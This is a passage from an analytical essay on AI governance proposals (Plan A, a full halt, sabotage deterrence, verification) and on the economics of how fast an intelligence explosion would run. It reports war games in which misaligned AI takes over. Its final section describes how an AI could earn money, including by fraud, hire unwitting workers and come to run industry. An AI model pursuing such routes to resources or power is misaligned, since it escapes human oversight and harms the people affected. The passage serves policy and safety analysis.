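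Governments could then allow further development only if companies had adequate safety measures, or limit how much capability may grow in a given period. Such a limit requires a measure of capability that still works as AI improves, and the best systems have already outgrown METR's test of the length of tasks AI can complete. Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare emergency plans, rehearse them in war games, and arrange with data centre operators how to pause particular research projects.

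Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for some of the same things in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. A company can bring in evaluators without waiting for others, and Anthropic promised to do so. Evaluators alone do not slow progress, but without them nobody could tell whether companies were keeping to an agreed pace.

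Kokotajlo suggested a blunter rule to 80,000 Hours. He thinks leading companies use perhaps half of their computing power for research and training, and he would have the government limit that share to 20 per cent, leaving the rest for customers. Officials could check this without understanding the research. He tentatively guessed that the limit would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent.

The obvious objection to national rules is that other countries will not follow them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIRI, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Kokotajlo replies that slowing American progress would also slow Chinese progress, because Chinese developers get many of their ideas from American ones by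 reading what they publish, spying, and training models on the outputs of American models. Both claims can be true, since copying helps a follower catch up but not get ahead. A moderate slowdown by one country is therefore easier to defend than a complete stop.

### Plan A

In July 2026, AI Futures Project published a much more ambitious proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, whereas the group's earlier one, *AI 2027*, was a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

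In the scenario, the two governments make their deal in 2029. They declare where their AI chips are, let each other inspect the sites, and stop all new training for about six months. During the halt, engineers refit existing data centres so they can serve customers but cannot train large models. Companies then resume research in new data centres, where they must publish their methods and a running record of their experiments, though customers' conversations stay private.

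Kokotajlo prefers publication to ordinary inspections because a company could break the rules between visits or disguise dangerous training as harmless safety research. Rival companies would have the skill to notice violations and a reason to complain. Some of his co-authors thought normal auditing would probably be enough. Kokotajlo considers full openness perhaps the part of the plan least likely to happen.

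Open research would also let other companies and countries catch up. Without an intelligence explosion, a six-month lead would amount to only six months of ordinary progress, too little to dominate everyone else. Governments would let AI advance to the level of top human experts by the mid-2030s and hold it there while vast numbers of these systems worked on alignment. If the systems failed to solve it, the pause could continue indefinitely.

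This is slow only compared with what would otherwise happen. At its fastest, the economy in the scenario doubles every year. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work, and the government supports people with a dividend.

Each country would regulate its own companies, watch what the others were doing, and bargain or make threats when something alarmed it. There would be no world regulator. Kokotajlo worries most that a regulator will approve a dangerous AI system by mistake, most likely in the early years. Even with Plan A in place, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent.

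The group has also played about a hundred war games on the arrival of superintelligence. About ten of them started with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But in roughly two games, the players didn't open up the research and restricted computing power so tightly that safety researchers made little progress. Then a new American administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Games reflect their players' assumptions, so they are weak evidence about how likely any outcome is, but they illustrate how a government could pause for several years and gain very little safety.

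The plan's own authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at only 5 to 20 per cent. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that they also see about a 48 per cent chance of the agreement collapsing or being seriously weakened within ten years. He objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. Kokotajlo partly agrees with critics on this point. He now wishes the scenario had started with American regulation, which many voters already want, and moved to China afterwards. A government that had already restrained its own companies would also be more convincing when it asked another to do the same.

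### Secret projects

A government could sign such a deal and still build a hidden data centre. Kokotajlo replies that about 99 per cent of the computing power useful for AI progress sits in large data centres, which are hard to hide. His team worked through a case in which China runs smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. A defence of the plan in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that even a well-prepared secret project would have only about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal.

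How much that would slow the project depends on how strongly AI progress responds to computing power. AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If that ratio holds at every scale, speed is proportional to computing power raised to the 0.7. The table applies this rule to an explosion that would have taken one year with the hardware available before the deal.

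| Hardware compared with before the deal | Speed of the explosion | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| One thirtieth (secret project) | One eleventh | About 11 years |
| The same | 1 | 1 year |
| 100 times (Plan A in 2033) | 25 times | About 15 days |
| 10,000 times (Plan A in 2040) | 625 times | About 14 hours |

On these figures, a secret project would be too slow to threaten a deal that lasted a few years, though published research could speed it up. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's leading companies to do it in months. People who fear secret projects on these grounds therefore have more reason to worry about the current race.

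His argument is weaker if someone discovers a far more efficient way to train AI. A reader commenting on the announcement by AI Futures Project thought this likely, and feared that open research would spread the method to everyone. The reader wanted governments to restrict publication, as they have with military radar and nuclear weapons. One of the plan's authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, but was open to stricter limits if politicians would support them. Even if secrecy kept such a method to the American and Chinese governments, each could use it without the other knowing.

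### Hardware built during the deal

The last two rows of the table describe what may be the most serious flaw in Plan A. The deal holds back improvements in software but lets countries keep building data centres, so if the deal failed, the race that followed would be far faster than the one it had prevented. Tom Davidson compares the new hardware to dry tinder in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Companies would also know of powerful methods that regulators had banned, and anyone who cheated could start using them at once.

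The times in the table are probably too short. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that if an experiment takes a week to produce a result, more computers will not produce it sooner. Fitting a year of progress into a day would require researchers to avoid nearly every such delay. Even so, an intelligence explosion lasting a few months could be too fast for governments to handle.

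As a safeguard, Plan A would let the United States and China each destroy the other's new hardware, with little loss of life, if their deal collapsed. Chips in each country's data centres would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the other country. The new data centres would also be built in places the rival could easily reach, such as Mongolia for the American ones and Canada for the Chinese ones.

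Davidson doubts that governments would notice cheating and act on it within days, as they might have to. He doubts even more that they would choose to act. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here discourage a country from punishing a cheat, since it would lose its own data centres in return. The punishing country might also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the cheat from rebuilding, and by then these could make up most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario for 2040, it has a little over half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both sides fall back on the older chips they have kept in storage.

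Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that threatening another country's data centres should have serious consequences for the country that does it, because otherwise countries would do it over ordinary trade disputes. He argued that a government that expected to lose everything would still accept those consequences, and that if no government was that frightened, the danger would probably be smaller. This is reasonable when the danger is obvious. It does not help much if an American company has a persuasive but mistaken argument that its superintelligence will be safe, and other countries hesitate for a week.

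Davidson suggests that very reliable AI could destroy a cheating party's data centres without waiting for human approval. This would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could wreck the world economy, and people would have to trust AI with great destructive power.

He also suggests the opposite of Plan A, which is to ban new data centres and let software improve slowly. If that deal failed, the racers would still need years to build more hardware. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement guessed that heavy limits on the supply of computing power might add 15 to 30 years. Kokotajlo calls Davidson's version very reasonable but sees two drawbacks: nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and existing safety methods are more likely to fail on new kinds of AI than on larger versions of familiar ones. Extra hardware could also make it possible to use a safe method that needed ten times as much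 computing power, such as making AI reason in words that people can read.

Forethought accepts that improving AI through hardware is probably safer while the deal holds, and is unsure which plan is better overall. Davidson would still start with software, because countries that change their minds can build data centres later but will be very reluctant to destroy existing ones. This is a strong argument while nobody knows whether the threat of destruction would work. The flaw matters less to people who are more pessimistic about the present race, because if an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster can hardly make things worse. But if limits on computing power would otherwise have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create a new danger.

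### A full halt

Plan S is AI Futures Project's name for stopping all work on more capable AI. The group takes the idea seriously but expects a shutdown treaty to break down eventually, after which companies would race again. Even a slow secret project would also overtake open projects that had stopped advancing, whereas under Plan A the open projects could stay ahead. And people would go without expert-level AI, which could help with alignment and make the world much richer.

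Supporters of Plan S, a full halt, trust regulators less. Plan A requires officials to decide again and again whether a new system is safe, and one wrong decision could be fatal. Under a full halt, they would not have to make those decisions. Kokotajlo agrees that people who are very afraid of such mistakes should prefer Plan S, and says he might switch to it himself if he became convinced that a deal could last for decades.

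Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement of this kind. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be far above the risks that governments accept from nuclear power and other industries. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress before AI could automate AI research, and would pressure other countries to join, with sanctions if necessary. People could keep using existing AI.

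The agreement would ban new AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover new models of its size. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored building.

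A rough calculation explains the choice of 16 chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 would take a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one. Someone could therefore train a small model unnoticed, but a banned run would take years unless they hid many more chips.

As algorithms improve, these limits would become less effective because developers could train more capable AI with the same number of operations. The agreement would therefore also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this. This is the weakest part of the proposal because ideas are much harder to track than chips. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it now, but concede that advances in AI could make it less effective and that the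 political will does not yet exist.

Supporters of a long halt also need to explain how people would use the time. One reader of AI Futures Project's announcement, who thought people might be further from solving alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, wanted to use the halt to make people more intelligent. One Plan A author replied that greatly raising most people's intelligence was very unlikely even within 60 years. A 20-year halt could be extremely valuable if human researchers make steady progress without stronger AI, but they could waste much of it if they need expert-level AI to help them.

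### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a way to restrain rivals who cannot reach an agreement. They argued that once states understand what superintelligence would mean for their security, each will sabotage any foreign project that threatens it, a situation they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government that expected hackers to ruin its training runs, or missiles to hit its data centres, would have less reason to race for dominance.

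The main difficulty is knowing when to act. An intelligence explosion driven by better software could happen inside existing data centres, where outsiders would see little of it. A state that waited for proof might act too late, but acting on a false alarm might start a war. One reply is that AI companies are poor at keeping secrets, and Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has already penetrated all the American ones. States could also make mistakes less likely by announcing in advance what they would not tolerate, and Chan and colleagues want them to clarify whether and how they would deter others. Sabotage may still be a poor way to gain time for safety work, since each side would have good reason to hide its research.

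### Checking that rivals comply

Critics of an agreement often say the technology to verify it does not exist. Kokotajlo answers that the United States and China could start immediately by sending people into each other's data centres to check that the machines are switched off. This would be very expensive because the shutdown would also stop customers from using the machines. He thinks a crash programme could get new, monitored data centres working in six to 18 months.

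Preparation would make a pause much cheaper. Kokotajlo estimates that developing and making the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that including it in new data centres would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to their price. He also wants a device, not yet built, that would let a rival's AI inspect a company's research and report only whether the company has broken the rules. The AI would then be destroyed. Scher and colleagues would start with human inspectors who have constant access to the chips, and later replace some of their visits with tamper-resistant controls. Their plan also requires governments to find existing chips by tracing sales, monitoring electricity use and inspecting suspicious sites.

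### Abuse of power and the cost of waiting

A government that can pause AI research can also misuse that power. Chan and colleagues warn that badly written rules could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. Scher and colleagues admit that their own agreement would create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think it would create fewer than the present course. Kokotajlo argues that Plan A would make a dictatorship harder to establish, because no one could build a secret lead and the public could see what values developers were giving their AI. He would also have a congressional committee or the Supreme Court oversee the president's decisions. These protections are useful, but in one of his team's war games the American president still became a dictator, with the help of aligned AI, and divided the world with China's leader. Fixed limits on training leave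 less room for favouritism than case-by-case approval, though officials would have to revise them as algorithms improved.

Delay could also lead to more deaths, because AI might otherwise cure diseases years earlier. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence prevented every death from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a ten-year delay would lead to about 600 million additional deaths. Since about 8 billion people are alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points, without counting anyone born later. Someone who puts the whole risk at 1 per cent could reasonably reject such a delay on this basis, unless they give great weight to future generations. Plan A would lead to fewer additional deaths than this calculation implies, since expert-level AI would be working on medicine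 for several years before 2040. A full halt lasting decades would lead to considerably more.

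## How long the stage would last if AI automates AI research

A ten-year delay matters far more if AI would otherwise go from expert-level research to superintelligence in months than if that would take decades. How long the intermediate stage lasts depends on how soon AI can do AI research without people and how fast progress becomes after that. To estimate how fast progress would be after automation, researchers have borrowed a model from the economics of innovation that is simple enough to work through by hand.

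### The standard model

Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for research effort, which today mostly means people. Chan and colleagues use the equation

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where dA/dt is the rate at which software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the proportion by which software improves in a given time:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

Doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Doubling software quality divides the growth rate by 2^β, because researchers find the easy ideas first. While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire.

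Under full automation, doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next one. Chan and colleagues write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady pace, and if r is below 1, it gradually slows.

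The link between A and E is less certain when better software makes AI more capable instead of cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that a gain in capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, which they admit is questionable. They point out that even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, in which case the model would understate the value of smarter AI.

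### A worked example

Averaging estimates from three fields of AI research, Chan and colleagues take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76 per cent as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements now take to double the efficiency of training. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on. Progress is ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings, and nine doublings take

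4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that point, AI companies would make as much progress in about five weeks as they now make in a year. Without any acceleration, the same nine doublings would take 40 months.

The later doublings are so short that even an endless series of them would take only 4.5/0.24 months, or just under 19 months. Taken literally, the equation predicts infinitely good software in about a year and a half. Nobody expects this, and r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. The important question is how much progress AI makes before the equation stops applying.

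### How well anyone knows r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r by comparing the number of published papers, their measure of research effort, with how fast software had improved. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals are very wide. The interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) include values that imply explosive growth and values that imply a slowdown, and one of them starts at 0.38.

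The next table shows how long the stage would last for these values, with β held at 1 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 (lowest end of the three intervals) | 54% longer | About 33 years |
| 1 | The same | 40 months |
| 1.07 (low end for language models) | 5% shorter | 34 months |
| 1.39 (average in the worked example) | 24% shorter | 17 months |
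| 3.21 (high end for language models) | 78% shorter | Under 6 months |

Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. A count of language papers, for example, misses the computer vision work that produced a technique modern language models use. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried estimating effort from OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers after November 2022. On their figures, research inputs grew at a continuous rate of about 1.15 a year and software efficiency at about 1.1, which gives an r of roughly 0.96. That is just below the threshold, but this method leaves out what OpenAI learned from outsiders.

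Other errors could make estimates of r too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly in the years the estimates cover, and some new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Researchers may therefore have credited software with progress that depended on hardware, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would make the estimates too low.

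The value of 1.40 for λ is odd. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ were 1 and r were still 1.39, β would be 0.72 and λ − β only 0.28. Progress would then take about 23 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed of the acceleration depends on λ − β.

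### If doublings cannot become arbitrarily short

Suppose, for illustration, that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because researchers need that long to train and test a new system. In the worked example, the doubling time would reach this minimum after six doublings, or about 15 months.

| Doublings | Total improvement | At today's pace | Worked example | With a one-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
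| 9 | 512-fold | 40 months | 17 months | 18 months |
| 20 | About a million-fold | 90 months | Under 19 months | 29 months |
| 30 | About a billion-fold | 135 months | Under 19 months | 39 months |

The floor makes almost no difference to the first nine doublings, but it adds 20 months to a series of thirty. It also caps progress at 4.5 times its starting speed. People would have much longer to respond to the later, more dangerous systems. Even so, the thirty doublings would fit more than eleven years of progress into 39 months.

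Nobody knows how many doublings separate an AI that matches expert researchers from superintelligence. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times as efficient before it reached its limits. That is 20 to 53 doublings, which would take 29 to 62 months if each doubling took at least a month. The model describes only how fast software improves, so people have to guess what the improved software could do.

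### Explosive growth without infinity

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines why the standard model predicts infinite progress and whether a real process could behave that way. He defines r as 1 + λ − β, whereas Chan and colleagues define it as λ/β. Both versions cross 1 at the same point, where λ equals β, and they give almost the same number in the worked example because β is close to 1. They can differ more for other values. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.72, r is 1.39 by Chan and colleagues' definition and 1.28 by Ord's.

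In the standard model, any growth that outruns every exponential also reaches infinity by a fixed date. Ord shows that this result depends on the model's particular equation. For example, if software quality, A, improves at a rate proportional to A × log(A), it eventually overtakes any exponential curve but remains finite on every date. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers rose.

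Such cases are rare among continuous equations but become normal once a model accounts for AI improving in rounds. A developer has to design, train and test a system before it can help build its successor, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If every round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gains become.

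Progress can become infinite only if the rounds shrink fast enough for an endless series of them to fit into a limited time. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case. He imagined AI researchers who worked on making computers faster, and who themselves worked twice as fast after each doubling in computer speed. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, and the endless series would finish within four years. But if the rounds took one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length would grow without limit and progress would never become infinite. Ord proves that the rounds must shrink quickly enough and the improvements must add up to more than any finite amount, so even enormous gains per round cannot make up for rounds that shrink too slowly.

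Generation time is different from doubling time. Suppose each generation takes a month, and software doubles in the first month, quadruples in the second, improves eightfold in the third, and so on. After a year it would have doubled 78 times, although the generation time never changed. A minimum generation time therefore rules out infinite progress in a finite time, but progress can still be fast. The one-month floor in the table is a stricter assumption because it also limits software to one doubling a month.

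Ord thinks it is plausible that generation time will reach a minimum while each round continues to improve AI by a similar proportion. Growth would first accelerate as AI replaced slow human work, then continue at a high but steady rate, and finally level off as AI approached some limit. He warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up, which would deliver a decade of progress every year, could be dangerously fast. He suggests that governments consider requiring leading developers to report their generation times. This is good advice because developers already know how long their training runs take, while estimates of r depend on figures that nobody outside the companies has.

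### Whether computing power would hold AI back

Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and automation would not by itself provide more computers to run them on. How much this matters depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) investigates this by looking at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay.

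Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computing power, while below 1 the shortage eventually holds back progress however many researchers there are. Their basic model gave 2.58. But as AI systems grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. In theory, the elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

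We cannot tell from the data which model is right. There are only 27 yearly observations from four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its main models. That ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A more recent estimate suggests that OpenAI used about nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs that year. If the true ratio stayed constant, using the wrong one would have little effect on the results, but if the true ratio changed much over the decade, both results could be wrong.

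Between these extremes, Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which extra researchers always help but cannot fully replace computing power. They estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of research effort. If only the other third grows, r falls to a third of its original value, which lowers their central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Progress would then slow down after automation instead of accelerating.

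A bottleneck can also allow a large acceleration before it takes effect. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83, only slightly below the threshold. Even with unlimited AI labour, progress could then be at most about 30 times as fast as today, which is a year's progress in 12 days. If the elasticity were 0.5 and the two inputs mattered equally at the start, the same formula implies that unlimited AI labour could at most double the speed of progress.

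Better experiments could also ease the shortage. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might improve these methods. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly by giving randomly chosen teams different computing budgets and seeing how much each discovers. The test would be expensive at the scale of the largest models, but we would learn more from it than from another analysis of old company data.

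### Too many researchers at once

Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could run at least millions of AI researchers. They estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the average per run gives 20 million researchers, and they allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction.

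Putting that number into the standard model gives an absurd result. If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million overnight, a λ of 1.40 would make progress about 400,000 times as fast, and the first doubling would take 30 seconds instead of 4.5 months. The worked example avoids this by starting from today's pace, which leaves out any sudden jump when AI takes over the research. There would be a jump, but the model gives no sensible estimate of its size.

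The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative model that limits how much work researchers can do in parallel. In his model, adding researchers speeds up progress only to a point that depends on how good the software already is, since some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. The speed of an intelligence explosion then depends partly on how well AI systems can divide up a problem and combine their results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, explains in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that past growth rates are therefore not enough to predict an explosion. It describes the effect of these constraints as a delay, which seems right. AI might become much better at organising its own work, but nobody has measured how much better.

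### Tasks, data and training runs

As AI speeds up the rest of research, any part it cannot do will take up a growing share of the time. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of a system until another part holds it back. If two steps in training each account for half the cost, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost still falls only by about half. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

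Davidson and colleagues (2026) studied a broader feedback loop in which AI automates both software and hardware research. According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson's team found that fast enough automation could cause an explosion even while some tasks remained hard to automate. This is a mathematical result about what could happen in principle. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will slow everything else.

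Training data could be another obstacle, since the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models now learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the results. This method partly suits AI research, since an agent can change a training program and see whether it runs faster. It suits biology less because many answers come only from slow experiments. Self-improvement could therefore produce AI that is excellent at designing algorithms but much weaker at most other work.

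Long training runs are the most obvious limit on how quickly one generation of AI can follow another. The largest runs can take three months or more, so if every generation needed one, there could be only about four generations a year. Developers can avoid some of this delay by training an existing model further or by finding methods that reach the same ability in less time. It is unclear how much time either approach can save.

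### How close AI is to speeding itself up

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most useful attempt to measure the feedback loop before full automation, in which a more capable AI helps researchers build the next one. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise in the score made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. The actual figure since the launch of coding agents has been about 9 per cent, according to a rough calculation from engineers' reports.

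The threshold comes from two estimates. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which implies that a proportional increase in effort eventually produces an equal proportional increase in efficiency. They also estimate that each 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the score. A one-point gain in the score therefore has to increase research effort by about 15 per cent to produce another point. If it increases effort by only 9 per cent, it produces about 0.6 of a further point, and the gains shrink with each round.

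This result depends heavily on the inputs. Some estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues say software efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. If only that figure changed, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, which AI would already have passed. The threshold could also be higher than they calculated. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. If this means total research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold is higher. They call their calibration very rough and tentative, and think the loop is getting stronger. Chan and colleagues also think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

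The reports that Chan and colleagues want from companies would greatly improve these estimates. Outsiders have almost no information about how much computing power companies use to run AI researchers, as opposed to testing ideas. They also lack reliable figures for the computing power developers have used to train models since 2024.

Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development done by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This share does not measure how much faster the research has become. By the same reasoning as Narayanan's example of instant coding, finishing 26 per cent of the work instantly would make the whole only about 1.35 times as fast. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which suggests that AI also helps with work that people still lead. We cannot tell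 from this finding whether the pace will keep rising, as the standard model requires, or settle at a higher level.

Other measures are similarly hard to interpret. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic has reported a figure of about four times for one of its models. Faster work on individual tasks may not speed up research equally, since people may spend the time they save on less valuable work or wait for experiments to finish. The two case studies that Narayanan and Kapoor describe test open-ended research more directly, and the agents fell short in them. Agents have done better on narrower problems. One automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

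### What time horizons can and cannot tell us

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of how much work AI can do alone. Researchers time skilled people on a set of computer tasks, test AI on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours means the AI completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean the AI can work for two hours without a mistake, or that it needs two hours to finish.

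The horizon doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Based on the faster trend, some researchers tentatively expect AI to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. The horizon would have to double a little more than five times to grow from 16 hours to four months of full-time work (about 640 hours). That would take 16 months at the faster rate and about three years at the slower one.

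The starting point is also uncertain because METR's longest tasks take people about 16 hours, and METR does not consider its tests reliable beyond that. Longer tasks are expensive to create, since someone has to pay skilled people to complete them. Models that cheat can also distort the results.

Ord's more basic objection is that a time horizon partly measures reliability, like the time a machine runs between breakdowns. If an AI stopped making mistakes on this kind of task, its horizon would become infinite, but it might still be unable to learn a new skill on the job or have an original idea. A sharp rise in the horizon could therefore look like an intelligence explosion when the AI had only gone from nearly perfect to perfect on a limited set of tasks. Time horizons are good evidence that agents can take over longer pieces of routine work, but much weaker evidence that they can run a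 research programme.

### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research and finally works alone. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

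The researchers interviewed disagreed about how hard the remaining steps would be. Most of those at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected to need new ideas. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished between carrying out an experiment and choosing a good one, and often expected choosing to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the few ideas that will prove important, so training an AI to recognise them would be very difficult.

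Company researchers told Field and colleagues that they had seen earlier objections to AI progress turn out to be wrong. They also have better access to the newest systems. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies benefit when investors share that expectation. Academics have the opposite incentive, since some fear that colleagues will think them cranks for discussing an intelligence explosion. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the reasons they gave are more useful than the number on each side. The interviews took place before most of the recent rise in automation at Anthropic.

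Forecasts of when automation will be complete differ widely. Kokotajlo gives an even chance of full automation by the end of 2028, which fits the faster trend in time horizons. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years, though AI research could be automated well before those jobs. If full automation arrives at the end of 2028 and the worked example holds, nine doublings would be complete by about the middle of 2030. Thirty doublings, each taking at least a month, would last until early 2032. If r is 0.38, the lowest value in the table, the first nine doublings alone would last until about 2061.

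## When AI could acquire large resources or leave Earth

An AI that had automated AI research would still depend on people for chips and electricity, since better software does not by itself produce either. To gain power in the physical world, it would need people or machines to act for it. It would probably start by paying people, then run factories, and then use robots to build more robots. Industry beyond Earth and self-copying probes would come later. At each step, people would have fewer ways to stop it.

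### From hired labour to robots that build robots

An AI could earn money without a body, by trading, writing software or committing fraud, and could then pay people to do physical work. Some of these workers might never learn who employed them. But a person or company would have to hold the AI's property, and suppliers might ask questions about large orders of chips or machine tools. Governments could freeze its accounts and raid its buildings, as they do with wealthy criminals. An AI working openly for a company would avoid most of these problems, because its owners would buy the machines and put it in charge of them. It could come to run a great deal of industry this way.

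Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, divide the growth that would follow into three phases.

| Phase | Estimated growth | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | Output rises tenfold within a few years | Productivity gains from better direction |
| Robots replace human workers | Doubling about once a year | Current physical technology, with AI doing all the mental work |
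| Very small machines build almost anything (nanotechnology) | Doubling in days or weeks | Living things that copy themselves |

A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, so if the first phase took three to five years, output would double every 11 to 18 months. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the fastest-growing machine populations to double in days or weeks, because populations of some organisms already do.

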